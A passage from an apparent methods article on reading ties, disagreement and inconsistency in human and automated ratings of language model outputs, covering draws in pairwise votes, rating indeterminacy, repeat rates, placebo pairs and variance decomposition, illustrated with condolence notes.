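*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* tested the usual interpretation on three public datasets of votes: 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web, and 30,000 of models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. The study went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. It then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when it scored the predictions.

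Skipping the updates made the predictions slightly better, even though the ratings lost a third or more of their data. The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for three other, more elaborate rating systems. Elo's accuracy on the search dataset, for example, rose from 43.94% to 45.03%. Skipping the same number of updates at random barely changed accuracy, so the gain does not come from using fewer votes.

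To examine which votes end in draws, the study also used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 user queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and on those rated 0 for subjectivity (risk ratio 1.35). If 35% of other votes ended in draws, a risk ratio of 1.37 would mean that about 48% of votes on the easiest queries did.

By contrast, across all 106,000 text comparisons, draws were about equally common at nearly every size of gap between the two models' ratings. They were only slightly rarer among the 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps, where the risk ratios were between 0.89 and 0.96. If draws reflected parity, they should have become much rarer as the gap grew.

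A draw on one prompt can be an accurate verdict on the two outputs, but it is weak evidence that the two models are equally good in general. It is better evidence when the prompt usually separates strong models from weak ones, because a weaker model would probably have lost.

Queries rated 5, the most subjective, were less likely than others to end in a draw. The study suggests that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions. This suggests that users often have preferences even when no answer is objectively right, as with the condolence note. An even split of votes on such prompts would then be more likely to reflect opposed tastes than an even split on a factual question, where both models may have given the same answer. The evidence is indirect, though, because each vote came from one user and a language model rated how subjective the queries were.

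All of these results treat draws as a single category, even though voters on LMArena can say that both outputs are bad. Two notes that both offend the colleague may be equally bad, but neither is acceptable. Merging "both bad" votes with ties between good outputs could also hide a difference between easy and hard queries. If easy queries produce draws because both outputs are good and hard ones because both are bad, the overall draw rate might change little with difficulty. A study of acceptability therefore needs separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad", and should count only "both good" votes as evidence that the outputs are equally acceptable.

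### Equal or incomparable?

Two raters who can't choose between two good outputs might both mark a tie, but for different reasons. One finds outputs A and B equally good. The other is torn between A's warmth and B's tact and can't say how much of one makes up for the other. For the second rater, the outputs may be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.

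Philosophers distinguish equal options from incomparable ones by slightly improving one of them. Suppose A+ is a copy of A with one clumsy phrase removed. If A and B are exactly equal, A+ must be better than B, so the rater should choose A+. If A and B are incomparable, the rater may still be unable to choose between A+ and B, because removing a clumsy phrase does not settle how to weigh warmth against tact.

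The same test can help with the original 20 to 20 split. The following table shows the expected votes if forty raters make three forced choices, assuming that everyone who reads the notes can see that A+ is better than A, and that raters who cannot compare two notes pick one at random.

| | A against B | A+ against A | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds A and B equal | 20 to 20 | 40 to 0 | 40 to 0 |
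| Everyone finds A and B incomparable | 20 to 20 | 40 to 0 | 20 to 20 |
| Half strongly prefer A, half strongly prefer B | 20 to 20 | 40 to 0 | 20 to 20 |
| Everyone clicks at random | 20 to 20 | 20 to 20 | 20 to 20 |

The three votes together can identify equality and random clicking, but they can't distinguish incomparability from opposed tastes. A small improvement to A neither wins over people who strongly prefer B nor helps people who can't compare the notes. A tie button separates these two cases because raters with strong tastes will not press it.

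If raters see A and B as equal, a small improvement to A should win it nearly all the votes against B. If they see the two as incomparable, or have strong and opposite tastes, the same improvement may not change the vote. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the change was worthless, even though all forty raters would pick the new version of A over the old one.

The test has a weakness when raters ignore small differences. Suppose a rater scores each note and calls a tie whenever two scores are within one point of each other. B scores 0.8 points more than A, so the rater calls a tie. A+ scores 1.2 points more than A, so the rater prefers A+. But A+ scores only 0.4 points more than B, so the rater calls another tie. A and B therefore seem to fail the test for equality, as an incomparable pair would, even though the rater scored all three notes on a single scale.

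Larger improvements help test whether a threshold explains a tie. With a threshold of one point, a tie means that B is at most one point ahead of A, so improving A by more than two points must lead the rater to choose it. If the rater remains undecided after a substantial improvement, a threshold is a less likely explanation. But a very large improvement would probably lead almost anyone to choose A, however hard they found the original comparison. A study can therefore measure how much A has to improve before a rater chooses it, which is a matter of degree.

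Uncertainty is another possible explanation. A rater may believe that one note is better for this particular colleague without knowing which, and a small edit would not resolve the doubt. When slightly improving one option still doesn't make it preferred, philosophers disagree over whether the options are truly incomparable or the chooser is just uncertain. In a study of outputs, extra context can sometimes settle the question. If the rater chooses easily after learning that the colleague is religious, the notes were comparable and the prompt had left out something important.

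A simpler approach is to give raters one button for "equally good" and another for "cannot compare". In an extension of their model, Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons reveal how much of α belongs to each state instead of only the total. This works only if raters understand the labels as intended, and "cannot compare" is not an everyday judgement. The small-improvement test relies on raters' choices instead of their descriptions of their state of mind, but it requires extra comparisons and a carefully edited output. A study could use the separate buttons throughout and run the test on a small sample to check whether raters use the buttons as intended.

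### When one rater accepts several answers

A tie button works when raters compare two outputs, but in many tasks, raters classify or score a single output. A rater may still think that more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within one person. For example, a rater asked whether a note is too religious for a workplace may think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, depending on what "too religious" means and where the people work.

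Their framework compares the answer that a rater gives in a forced choice with the rater's response set. For a yes-or-no question, there are three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both. The distribution of true response sets across raters is θ*, and the distribution of forced answers is O. The framework links them through

O = F(Eθ*)

Here the matrix E describes rating error, such as misreading, and the matrix F describes how raters turn a response set into a single answer. F has no effect on a rater who accepts only one answer. For a rater who accepts both, F gives the probability of choosing each.

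Suppose that 8 of the 40 raters accept only "yes", 16 accept only "no" and 16 accept both. If nobody makes an error, E has no effect. Suppose also that raters who accept both answers choose "yes" as the safer one three times out of four. Then 12 of them say "yes" and 4 say "no", so the forced choice produces 8 + 12 = 20 votes for "yes" and 16 + 4 = 20 for "no".

Now suppose a quarter of the raters with only one acceptable answer misread the question and give the opposite answer. Two people move from "yes" to "no" and 4 move from "no" to "yes". That leaves 10 raters answering "yes", 14 answering "no" and 16 who find both acceptable. If those 16 play safe as before, the result is 22 votes for "yes" and 18 for "no". Error, caution and actual opinion all affect this result, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

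The original 20 to 20 result would also have occurred if twenty raters had accepted only "yes" and twenty only "no". A count of acceptable answers reveals the difference:

| | 8 accept "yes", 16 accept "no", 16 accept both | 20 accept "yes", 20 accept "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 20 "yes", 20 "no" | 20 "yes", 20 "no" |
| Raters who find "yes" reasonable | 24 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Raters who find "no" reasonable | 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

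A company that withholds a note when at least 55% of raters find "yes" reasonable would withhold it in the first case and release it in the second. A company that releases any note with broad support for "no" would do the opposite.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, forced answers reveal the distribution of response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that it has one option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if it has a "maybe" option and instructions to pick it when both answers are reasonable. A clearly defined tie option does the same for a forced choice between two outputs.

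A single tie option is not enough when raters pick the best of four outputs. Raters could choose any of 15 combinations of the four condolence notes, from a single note to all four, which is too many to list separately. It is much easier to let raters tick every acceptable note, as the Malaysian participants in *Hidden Consensus* did. If researchers also need to know which note raters prefer, they can then ask them to mark the best one, with an option for "no favourite".

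### Choosing an automated judge

Developers usually choose an automated judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters, and Guerdan and colleagues show how a forced choice can distort this check. Suppose that a judge, answering repeatedly, finds only "yes" reasonable 20% of the time, only "no" 40% of the time and both 40% of the time, the same proportions as the forty raters. When it finds both reasonable but must choose one, it always says "no", unlike the raters. Its forced answers are therefore 20% "yes" and 80% "no", while the raters split evenly. The judge looks like a poor match even though it finds each answer reasonable as often as the raters do.

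A second judge might never accept both answers and split evenly between "yes" and "no". Its forced answers would match the raters' perfectly, but it would be wrong about how many raters find each answer reasonable. A developer who compared only forced answers would pick the second judge. Any systematic difference in how people and judges handle borderline cases can have this effect, such as a judge declaring ties less often than people do.

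Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case they report, judges selected by standard agreement on forced choices performed 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

An August 2025 preprint, which used one fewer model, describes the design in detail. The tasks included judging whether a summary was fluent, whether it was factually consistent and whether a comment was toxic. Each model answered every item ten times as a forced choice and ten times by selecting all reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues then picked the best judge according to each measure of agreement and checked how it did in two uses. The first was filtering, where the judge should block the same outputs as human raters would. The second was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of outputs that are toxic.

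The models differed widely in how they resolved borderline cases. On the fluency task in the preprint, the estimated probability that a model would also accept the positive answer after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The same forced negative answer could thus be much weaker evidence from one judge than from another that the judge rejected the positive answer. The choice of measure did not always matter. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating how common the property was.

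The main weakness of these experiments is that the human response sets were hypothetical, because the existing datasets contained only forced answers from people. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of rates at which raters who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and they took that range from the models' behaviour. The losses they found are therefore what can happen if people resemble the models in this respect. Measuring what developers have actually lost by using forced choices would require response sets from real raters.

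Raters do not have to provide response sets for every item. In the preprint, 100 items with both forced answers and response sets were enough to estimate how raters turn one into the other. Applying that estimate to the remaining forced answers led to judges almost as good as those selected with full knowledge of the conversion. If collecting new ratings is impossible, the preprint recommends comparing the full distribution of people's forced answers with the judge's, instead of checking whether their most common answers match. This comparison takes into account how close a vote was, but it cannot recover which raters would have accepted both answers.

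The 100-item shortcut depends on raters handling borderline cases fairly uniformly, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in practice. Some people who find both answers reasonable may always say "yes" to be safe, while others always say "no", and the mix may vary by type of prompt. A conversion estimated on condolence notes could then be wrong for jokes. Spreading the extra items across the types of prompt in the study is safer than taking them all from one.

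## Repeated judgements and control pairs

One vote per rater cannot show whether the 20 to 20 split over the condolence notes came from opposed tastes or from chance. The simplest remedy is to show the raters the same two notes a week later and compare each person's two answers.

If 40 raters each choose by flipping a fair coin both times, about 10 will choose A twice (AA), 10 will choose B twice (BB) and 20 will switch. If instead 20 raters always prefer A and 20 always prefer B, nobody will switch.

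Suppose that 18 raters choose A twice, 18 choose B twice and 4 switch. Coin-flipping would produce so few switches less than once in ten million studies. The *repeat rate*, r, is the share of raters who give the same answer both times, here 36/40, or 0.9. It overstates the share with a stable taste, because a coin-flipper also repeats an answer half the time. If s is the share of raters with a stable taste and everyone else flips fairly, then

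r = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2r − 1

In this case s is 0.8. The 4 raters who switched imply another 4 who also chose at random but repeated their choice by luck. That leaves 32 raters with a stable preference, 16 for each note.

| | AA | BB | Switched | r | 2r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Example result | 18 | 18 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Everyone has a stable taste | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

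If raters without a stable preference choose at random, the share with one is 2r − 1, where r is the repeat rate. A repeat rate of 75% therefore means that only half the raters have a stable preference. Doubling r also doubles its uncertainty. For example, if forty raters give a 95% confidence interval for r of about 0.77 to 0.96, the stable share could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.92.

The stable share is a count of people only if each rater is either perfectly stable or perfectly random. If every rater instead had a favourite and picked it about 95% of the time, r would also be 0.9. A third showing would not separate the two cases, since 85% of raters would give the same answer all three times in both. It is safer to read 2r − 1 as a measure of how much of the voting reflects lasting differences between people. In the forced-choice model, τ = 2r − 1 − μ², which is 0.8 here because the vote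 is even.

### What distorts the repeat rate

The formula assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, that raters' preferences have not changed, and that raters with no preference are equally likely to choose either output. Memory breaks the first assumption. A rater who remembers choosing A may choose it again to seem consistent, which makes an arbitrary choice look like a preference. Mark Moody, writing about product tests at Burke Marketing Research, suggests that someone who picked A without conviction may instead pick B the second time to even things up. More than half of the indifferent raters would then switch, and the formula would understate the stable share.

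A longer delay between repeats makes evaluators less likely to remember their first answer but gives them more time to change their minds. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that compared intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the interval grew. A repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret without its interval. Where resources allow, a study could repeat some pairs after a day and others after a month. The direction of the switches may also reveal real changes of mind. Evaluators who choose by a fair coin flip switch from A to B about as often as from B to A, so if 14 of 16 switchers moved from A to B, something probably changed their opinions. Four switchers are too few to tell, because all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

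Position habits can distort the rate in either direction. Suppose 32 raters have a stable taste and the other 8 always click the left-hand note. If A is on the left both times, all 8 repeat their answer and r is 1. If the study swaps the notes the second time, all 8 switch, r is 0.8, and the formula gives a stable share of 0.6 when the true share is 0.8. Swapping is still better because it makes the habit detectable. All 8 switchers clicked left both times, whereas coin-flippers who switched would be equally likely to have clicked right both times. As with single votes, swapping does not help with raters who settle ties by length.

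People who compare language model outputs seem to have little position bias as a group. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no significant tendency to choose the first or second output. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the outputs appeared in random order, people chose the second almost exactly half the time, while three automated judges favoured it. These group averages would hide individual bias if equal numbers of people habitually chose the first output and the second.

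### How often people repeat themselves

Repeat rates for real outputs can be far below 0.9. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and the overall repeat rate was 68.0%. The formula gives a stable share of 0.36 overall, 0.48 for pairs where the rater had first called one output "much better" and 0.17 for "slightly better". These shares are probably too low, because raters could also answer "about the same" the second time, so a random answer would match less than half the time. Even so, preferences were not always stable, although the study had deliberately picked pairs that differed substantially in content.

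Ratings of a single property can be just as inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated the similarity of some pairs twice, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same score on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. With so few cases, the differences between the three could be due to chance.

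Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a larger contrast between two questions put to the same reader. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, such as "negotiation" or "return", three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the runs was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The study had only one reader, who had also invented the labels, so it can't show how common this is. But it is a reason not to treat consistency as a fixed trait of a rater, since someone who reliably notices which of two condolence notes is longer may still change their mind about which is kinder.

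A repeated judgement is also more informative when raters cannot see their first answers. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review errors that they or their colleagues had marked in machine translations. The translators left 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of a colleague's. The marks were on the screen, which probably raised both figures. When reviewing their own work, the translators also marked more errors, equal to 30% to 41% of the number they had first marked. So even careful experts miss a good deal on a first reading, and a rater may switch from A to B because they notice a flaw in A that they had overlooked.

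### Agreement within and between raters

Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading within-rater agreement (how often people agree with themselves) alongside between-rater agreement. Their *reliability-stability matrix* combines the two:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement within raters | Differing perspectives; a subjective item | A straightforward item |
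| Low agreement within raters | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality labels | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

Opposed tastes over the condolence notes belong in the top left cell. Indifference and carelessness both belong in the bottom left, so the matrix does not separate them.

Few researchers collect repeated judgements from the same rater. When Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing in 2022, they found only 56 that reported within-rater agreement. Most of these either repeated items in the same session or did not report the time between judgements.

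To test the matrix, they took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed. The tasks were to identify offensive language, to classify sentiment, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to decide whether an expression refers to something. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. After correction for chance, the average kappa was 0.23 for agreement with themselves and 0.04 for agreement with one another.

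When rating offensive language, people agreed with their own earlier answers on 74.4% of items and with one another on 68.3%, so most of the disagreement between them can be explained without lasting differences of opinion. For questions with two possible answers, the gap between these two rates is half of τ, provided that people's leanings stay the same between rounds. That makes τ only about 0.12 here, compared with about 0.8 in the condolence example, where the rates are 0.9 and about 0.5. The value for offensive language is lower than many people would expect, and it may not be typical, since the items were deliberately hard.

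Abercrombie and colleagues then checked whether the matrix could distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones. Two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and resolved their disagreements with a third. If the matrix works, subjective items should have higher within-rater agreement than ambiguous ones, and straightforward items should have high agreement both within and between raters. The three groups did not differ significantly (H = 2.734, p = 0.26). The supposedly subjective tasks, offence and sentiment, also did not differ from the two linguistic tasks in the expected way.

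This result is weak evidence against the matrix, because the test was unlikely to succeed even if the matrix is sound. Before their discussion, the two researchers barely agreed on which items were subjective, with kappas of 0.02, 0.11, 0.26 and 0.47 on the four tasks, and no measurement can match labels that are largely arbitrary. The items' positions in the matrix were also uncertain. With 16 people, a within-rater agreement of 74% on one item has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so chance must have put many items in the wrong cell. Selecting only contested items also narrowed the range of agreement, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

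The failure does count against using the matrix to diagnose single items, because even in the top left cell, disagreement on a prompt may reflect lasting differences in how people read it rather than in their taste.

How a study selects items for repetition also matters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 texts, including 220 chosen because the first scores diverged widely. Both said they did not remember their earlier scores. Each annotator's old and new scores correlated only moderately (0.579 and 0.419), but their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678. In the first round, the scores of every pair of annotators had correlated below 0.25 on the same texts.

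The selection of texts is a likelier explanation for the increased agreement than two people coming to share a view of subjectivity over four months without talking to each other. Texts with extreme disagreement include many on which someone made a mistake or had an unusual reaction, and most of these mistakes and reactions do not happen twice. The order of the texts, which changed the second time, may also have mattered, since one annotator suspected that a run of subjective texts had made the next one seem more objective. A study that repeats only its most contested pairs will therefore tend to find that raters are inconsistent and that disagreement fades. Repeating a random sample of pairs avoids this bias.

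### Careless or indifferent?

The 4 switchers in the condolence example might have read both notes and found nothing to choose between them, or they might not have read either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a model that shows why repeats cannot settle this. A rater gives a share η of their answers with care and tosses a coin for the rest. Even a careful answer is a coin toss with probability δ, because the rater has no firm preference. The repeat rate is then

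r = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

and 2r − 1 equals η(1 − δ). A repeat rate of 0.9 fixes this product at 0.8 but neither of its parts. Everyone may be careful with a fifth of their answers being toss-ups, or every careful answer may be firm with a fifth of all answers being careless.

In a *clear-winner pair*, one output is plainly worse, for example a condolence note that congratulates the colleague. A careful rater always picks the better output, and a careless one picks it half the time. If η is the share of judgements made carefully, the expected share of correct answers is (1 + η)/2. This does not depend on δ, so these pairs can be used to estimate η separately.

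| | η | δ | Repeat rate for A and B | Correct on clear-winner pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Some of each | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Carelessness only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |

If each of the forty raters judges five clear-winner pairs, carelessness alone would produce about 20 wrong answers out of 200, while indifference alone would produce none. The pairs are much less reliable for judging an individual rater, because someone who is careless a fifth of the time still has a 59% chance of getting all five right.

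Checking raters against an expert on ordinary pairs is a poor substitute. If careful people split evenly over A and B, a rater will agree with the expert half the time whether or not they read the notes. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three preference datasets, where most pairs are close, a company would have to check at least 100 to 500 answers per annotator to judge reasonably well how careful each one is. On a fourth dataset, where most preferences are clear, it would need to check far fewer.

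Raters may spot the blatant mistake in a clear-winner pair while skimming, then skim the subtler pairs too. The estimate of η is then too high, and some carelessness is mistaken for indifference. Less blatant flaws, such as the wrong relative's name, are a stricter test. Clear-winner pairs can also check whether raters have understood the instructions, but only if a misreading would lead to a different answer. Raters who think "best" means "best written" will reject the congratulations as readily as everyone else. A pair comparing an elegant five-sentence note with a plain two-sentence one would identify them, since the prompt asked for two sentences.

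Other evidence suggests that carelessness does not fully explain inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. *Tracing How Annotators Think* reports that annotators who went back and forth between the two outputs at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. The paper interprets this as indecision, and someone clicking at random would have no reason to go back and forth.

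### Should a study drop the raters who switch?

Market researchers often ask people to compare the same two products twice. In an example from Moody, 250 people compare two oatmeals twice, and 80 of them switch, 40 in each direction. Doubling the number of switchers gives an estimate of 160 people who cannot tell the oatmeals apart. Moody then discards the 80 switchers. Because they contributed equally to both products, oatmeal A keeps its lead of 24 votes, now among 170 people. The test statistic rises from about 1.5 to 1.83, which is significant at the 90% level. In a collection of 119 such tests, this procedure found 13 significant differences that a simple test would have missed. The estimated share of people who could not tell the products apart was often between 60% and 80%.

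This makes sense for a company looking for a winner. But if the question is whether two outputs are equally acceptable, it discards the most relevant evidence, because the people who switched may be the ones who would accept either output.

A gentler option is to give inconsistent raters less weight. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should act on their own initiative, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose choices are stable. This is meant to reduce noise while keeping real differences in preference, but it also reduces the influence of people who were indifferent between the actions, however carefully they read.

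Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result as well as make it clearer. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The study measured consistency on similar prompts, not identical ones, so some of these annotators may have been responding to real differences between prompts. Reporting results with and without inconsistent annotators at least shows how much the results depend on them.

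### Two copies of the same output

People often avoid a tie button even when they are indifferent. Consumer researchers measure this with an *identical pair*, also called a placebo pair, in which both samples are the same. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave people identical pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies. Most stated a preference, even though "no preference" was an option. Asking people to score how much they liked each sample reduced these false preferences only slightly.

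If people state preferences between identical samples, a stated preference between two different samples is weak evidence that they really prefer one. The expected share of people who state a preference between identical samples is called the *identicality norm*. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) traces the term to a 2012 paper by Ennis and Ennis. The norm can vary between product categories, so the norm for condolence notes can't be inferred from the norm for orange juice.

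Suppose forty raters compare notes A and B, with a tie button available, and another forty, recruited the same way, compare two copies of A.

| | First note | Second note | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Two copies of A | 12 | 12 | 16 |

The norm is 24/40, or 60%, whereas 90% of raters state a preference on the real pair. A chi-square test comparing the two rows gives 9.6 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.008), so at least some raters were responding to a difference between the notes. Their votes still split evenly, which points to opposed tastes, even without repeated judgements. If the real pair had also produced 12, 12 and 16, there would be no sign that anyone cared about the difference.

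If raters without a preference treat a real pair as they treat an identical one, the share with a real preference is

(stated preferences − norm) / (1 − norm)

or (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75. That is 30 of the forty raters. The other 10 account for the 4 ties and 6 of the stated preferences.

The norm is itself an estimate from forty people, and ignoring this exaggerates the evidence. If the researcher treated 60% as exact, the chi-square would be 15 and p about 0.0006. Christensen and colleagues found that the test proposed in 2012 produces too many false positives for this reason unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They compared five chi-square tests and identified two that behave well at ordinary sample sizes. (If the same raters judge both pairs, the two sets of answers are not independent, and the simple test above no longer applies.)

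Identical pairs can also identify people who avoid the tie button. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) note in *Paired Preference Tests* that excluding everyone who states a preference between identical samples greatly reduces the number of participants. Some questions about buying rather than liking led to fewer exclusions.

No one seems to have published an identicality norm for preferences between language model outputs. The closest case is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which gave each of its eight annotators two pairs with the same output on both sides, as an attention check. Of the 48 ratings, 46 were the maximum similarity score and the other two were the next highest. But the annotators were rating similarity, so the result does not show how many would have called one copy better.

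Identical control pairs may work less well for text than for taste tests. A person sipping two cups of the same juice can easily imagine a difference, but a reader can see that two short notes match word for word. Raters might therefore choose a tie more readily than they would for two different notes of equal merit. The norm for stated preferences would then be too low, and raters would seem to have more real preferences between different notes than they do. A pair that differs only in trivial wording may be a better control, though a few raters may care about the wording. In a forced choice, identical pairs cannot provide a norm because everyone has to state a preference, but they can still show how many raters favour the left-hand side.

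## Dividing rating variance into output quality, taste and error

When raters score outputs on a scale, repeated scores can show how much of the variation comes from the outputs, how much from the raters' tastes and how much from error. The worked example on restriction of range used assumed variances of 0.3 for taste and 0.2 for error. *Generalizability theory* can estimate such values from data. People often see it as an extension of classical test theory, according to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing. Classical test theory divides a score into a true value and a single error term, which generalizability theory splits further by source.

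Suppose that 25 raters score 20 condolence notes from 1 to 5, then score them all again a week later. The model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + output effect + rater severity + output-by-rater interaction + residual

Suppose the overall mean is 3.5. One note averages 3.7, so its output effect is +0.2. One rater's scores average 3.0, so that rater's severity effect is −0.5. The rater's predicted score for the note is therefore 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 3.2. The rater scores the note twice, giving it a 4 and then a 5. The average of 4.5 is 1.3 points above the prediction, and this difference is the interaction. The residuals are the differences between the two scores and their average, −0.5 and +0.5.

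The variance of each term is its *variance component*:

- O, the output variance, is how far the notes would differ in average score if everyone in the population of raters scored them. It is the closest thing in the data to differences in quality.
- S, the severity variance, is how far raters differ in their average scores.
- T, the interaction variance, is how far raters differ in which notes they favour. It is the estimate of taste.
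- E, the residual variance, covers whatever changes when the same rater scores the same note again. It includes lapses of attention, but also the wavering of a careful rater with no firm view, so it is broader than rating error.

Severity does not affect the ranking of the notes as long as every rater scores every note. It is also hard to interpret, because a rater with a high average may like most of the notes or may just use the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore infers personal taste only from the interaction.

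### How mean squares yield the estimates

An analysis of variance summarises the scores in four *mean squares*. With two occasions, the residual mean square is half the squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same note, averaged over all raters and notes. The interaction mean square measures how far each rater's average score for each note departs from the prediction. Part of the 1.3 points above may be luck, and noise alone would make the interaction mean square greater than zero, so estimating taste requires subtracting the residual mean square from it.

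The table shows the expected mean squares for m outputs, n raters and k occasions. The last two columns give their values in two invented studies, each with 20 notes, 25 raters and two occasions.

| Mean square | Expected value | High-taste study | High-error study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | E + kT + knO | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Raters | E + kT + kmS | 8.90 | 8.60 |
| Interaction | E + kT | 0.90 | 0.60 |
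| Residual | E | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Setting the observed mean squares equal to their expected values gives the estimates:

E = residual mean square

T = (interaction mean square − residual mean square) / k

O = (output mean square − interaction mean square) / kn

S = (rater mean square − interaction mean square) / km

In the high-taste study, T is (0.90 − 0.10)/2 = 0.40 and O is (3.40 − 0.90)/50 = 0.05. In the high-error study, T is (0.60 − 0.40)/2 = 0.10 and O is again 0.05. Severity has a variance of 0.20 in both. Many researchers now fit a mixed model instead, which can also handle missing scores. Kishore (2026) compared the two methods on simulated data in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* and found that they gave the same estimates to three decimals when no scores were missing.

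If each rater had scored each note only once, there would be no residual mean square, and the interaction mean square would estimate T + E, which is 0.50 in both studies. The other two mean squares would also have the same expected values in both studies, so the analysis could not tell the studies apart. Adding raters or notes would not help, because each new score would still combine a rater's taste for a note with that day's error.

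### Two studies with the same reliability

The reliability of a single rater's score, O/(O + T + E), is 0.05/0.55, or 0.09, in both studies. But if a rater scores the notes twice, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is

(O + T) / (O + T + E)

This is 0.82 in the high-taste study and 0.27 in the high-error study.

| | High-taste study | High-error study |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance (O) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
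| Taste variance (T) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error variance (E) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Correlation between one rater's two sets of scores | 0.82 | 0.27 |

In the high-taste study, raters have settled but differing views about the notes, so training them to be more consistent would achieve little. Dropping the raters who disagree with the majority would discard the main finding. The evaluator should first check that everyone understood the instructions in the same way and, if they did, find out which features divide the raters. Asking a particular user also makes sense, since one set of that user's scores is a good guide to what they will want next week.

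In the high-error study, most of the variation in a rater's scores would not recur if the rater scored the same notes again. The evaluator should therefore not infer different tastes from a single round of scores, and should use pairs with a clear winner to check whether the scores are unstable because raters are careless or because they are indifferent between the outputs. Raters may still differ in taste, because the taste variance T is twice the output-quality variance O.

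In both studies, raters disagree substantially in absolute terms. A third study might have an output variance of 0.005, a taste variance of 0.01 and an error variance of 0.04. Its single-rater reliability would also be 0.09, but raters would nearly always give a note almost the same score. An error variance of 0.04 could mean that when raters score the same notes again, 8% of scores change by one point and the rest stay the same. In this study, the notes are close to interchangeable for everyone. Percentage shares don't show this, so a study should also report the components in squared scale points.

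Studies that publish both correlations allow a rough version of this comparison. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice. Each person's two ratings of how male or female a face looked correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Most of the stable variation in the male/female ratings is therefore shared, while personal taste has a much larger role in the dominance ratings.

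### What averaging over raters does

If n raters each score every output k times, the reliability of the average is

O / (O + T/n + E/nk)

With 25 raters and one occasion, the reliability of the mean rating is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50/25), or 0.71, in both studies. Averaging reduces the effect of taste on the mean as much as the effect of error. So with a reliability of 0.71, another 25 raters would probably rank the notes in a similar order, but individual raters may still disagree with that order.

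Suppose note A would average 0.3 points more than note B if everyone scored them, and that tastes follow a normal distribution. In the high-taste study, about 37% of people would have a lasting preference for B. In the high-error study, about 25% would, and most of those preferences would be weaker. Increasing the panel to 500 raters would raise the reliability of the average to 0.98, but the same 37% would still prefer B.

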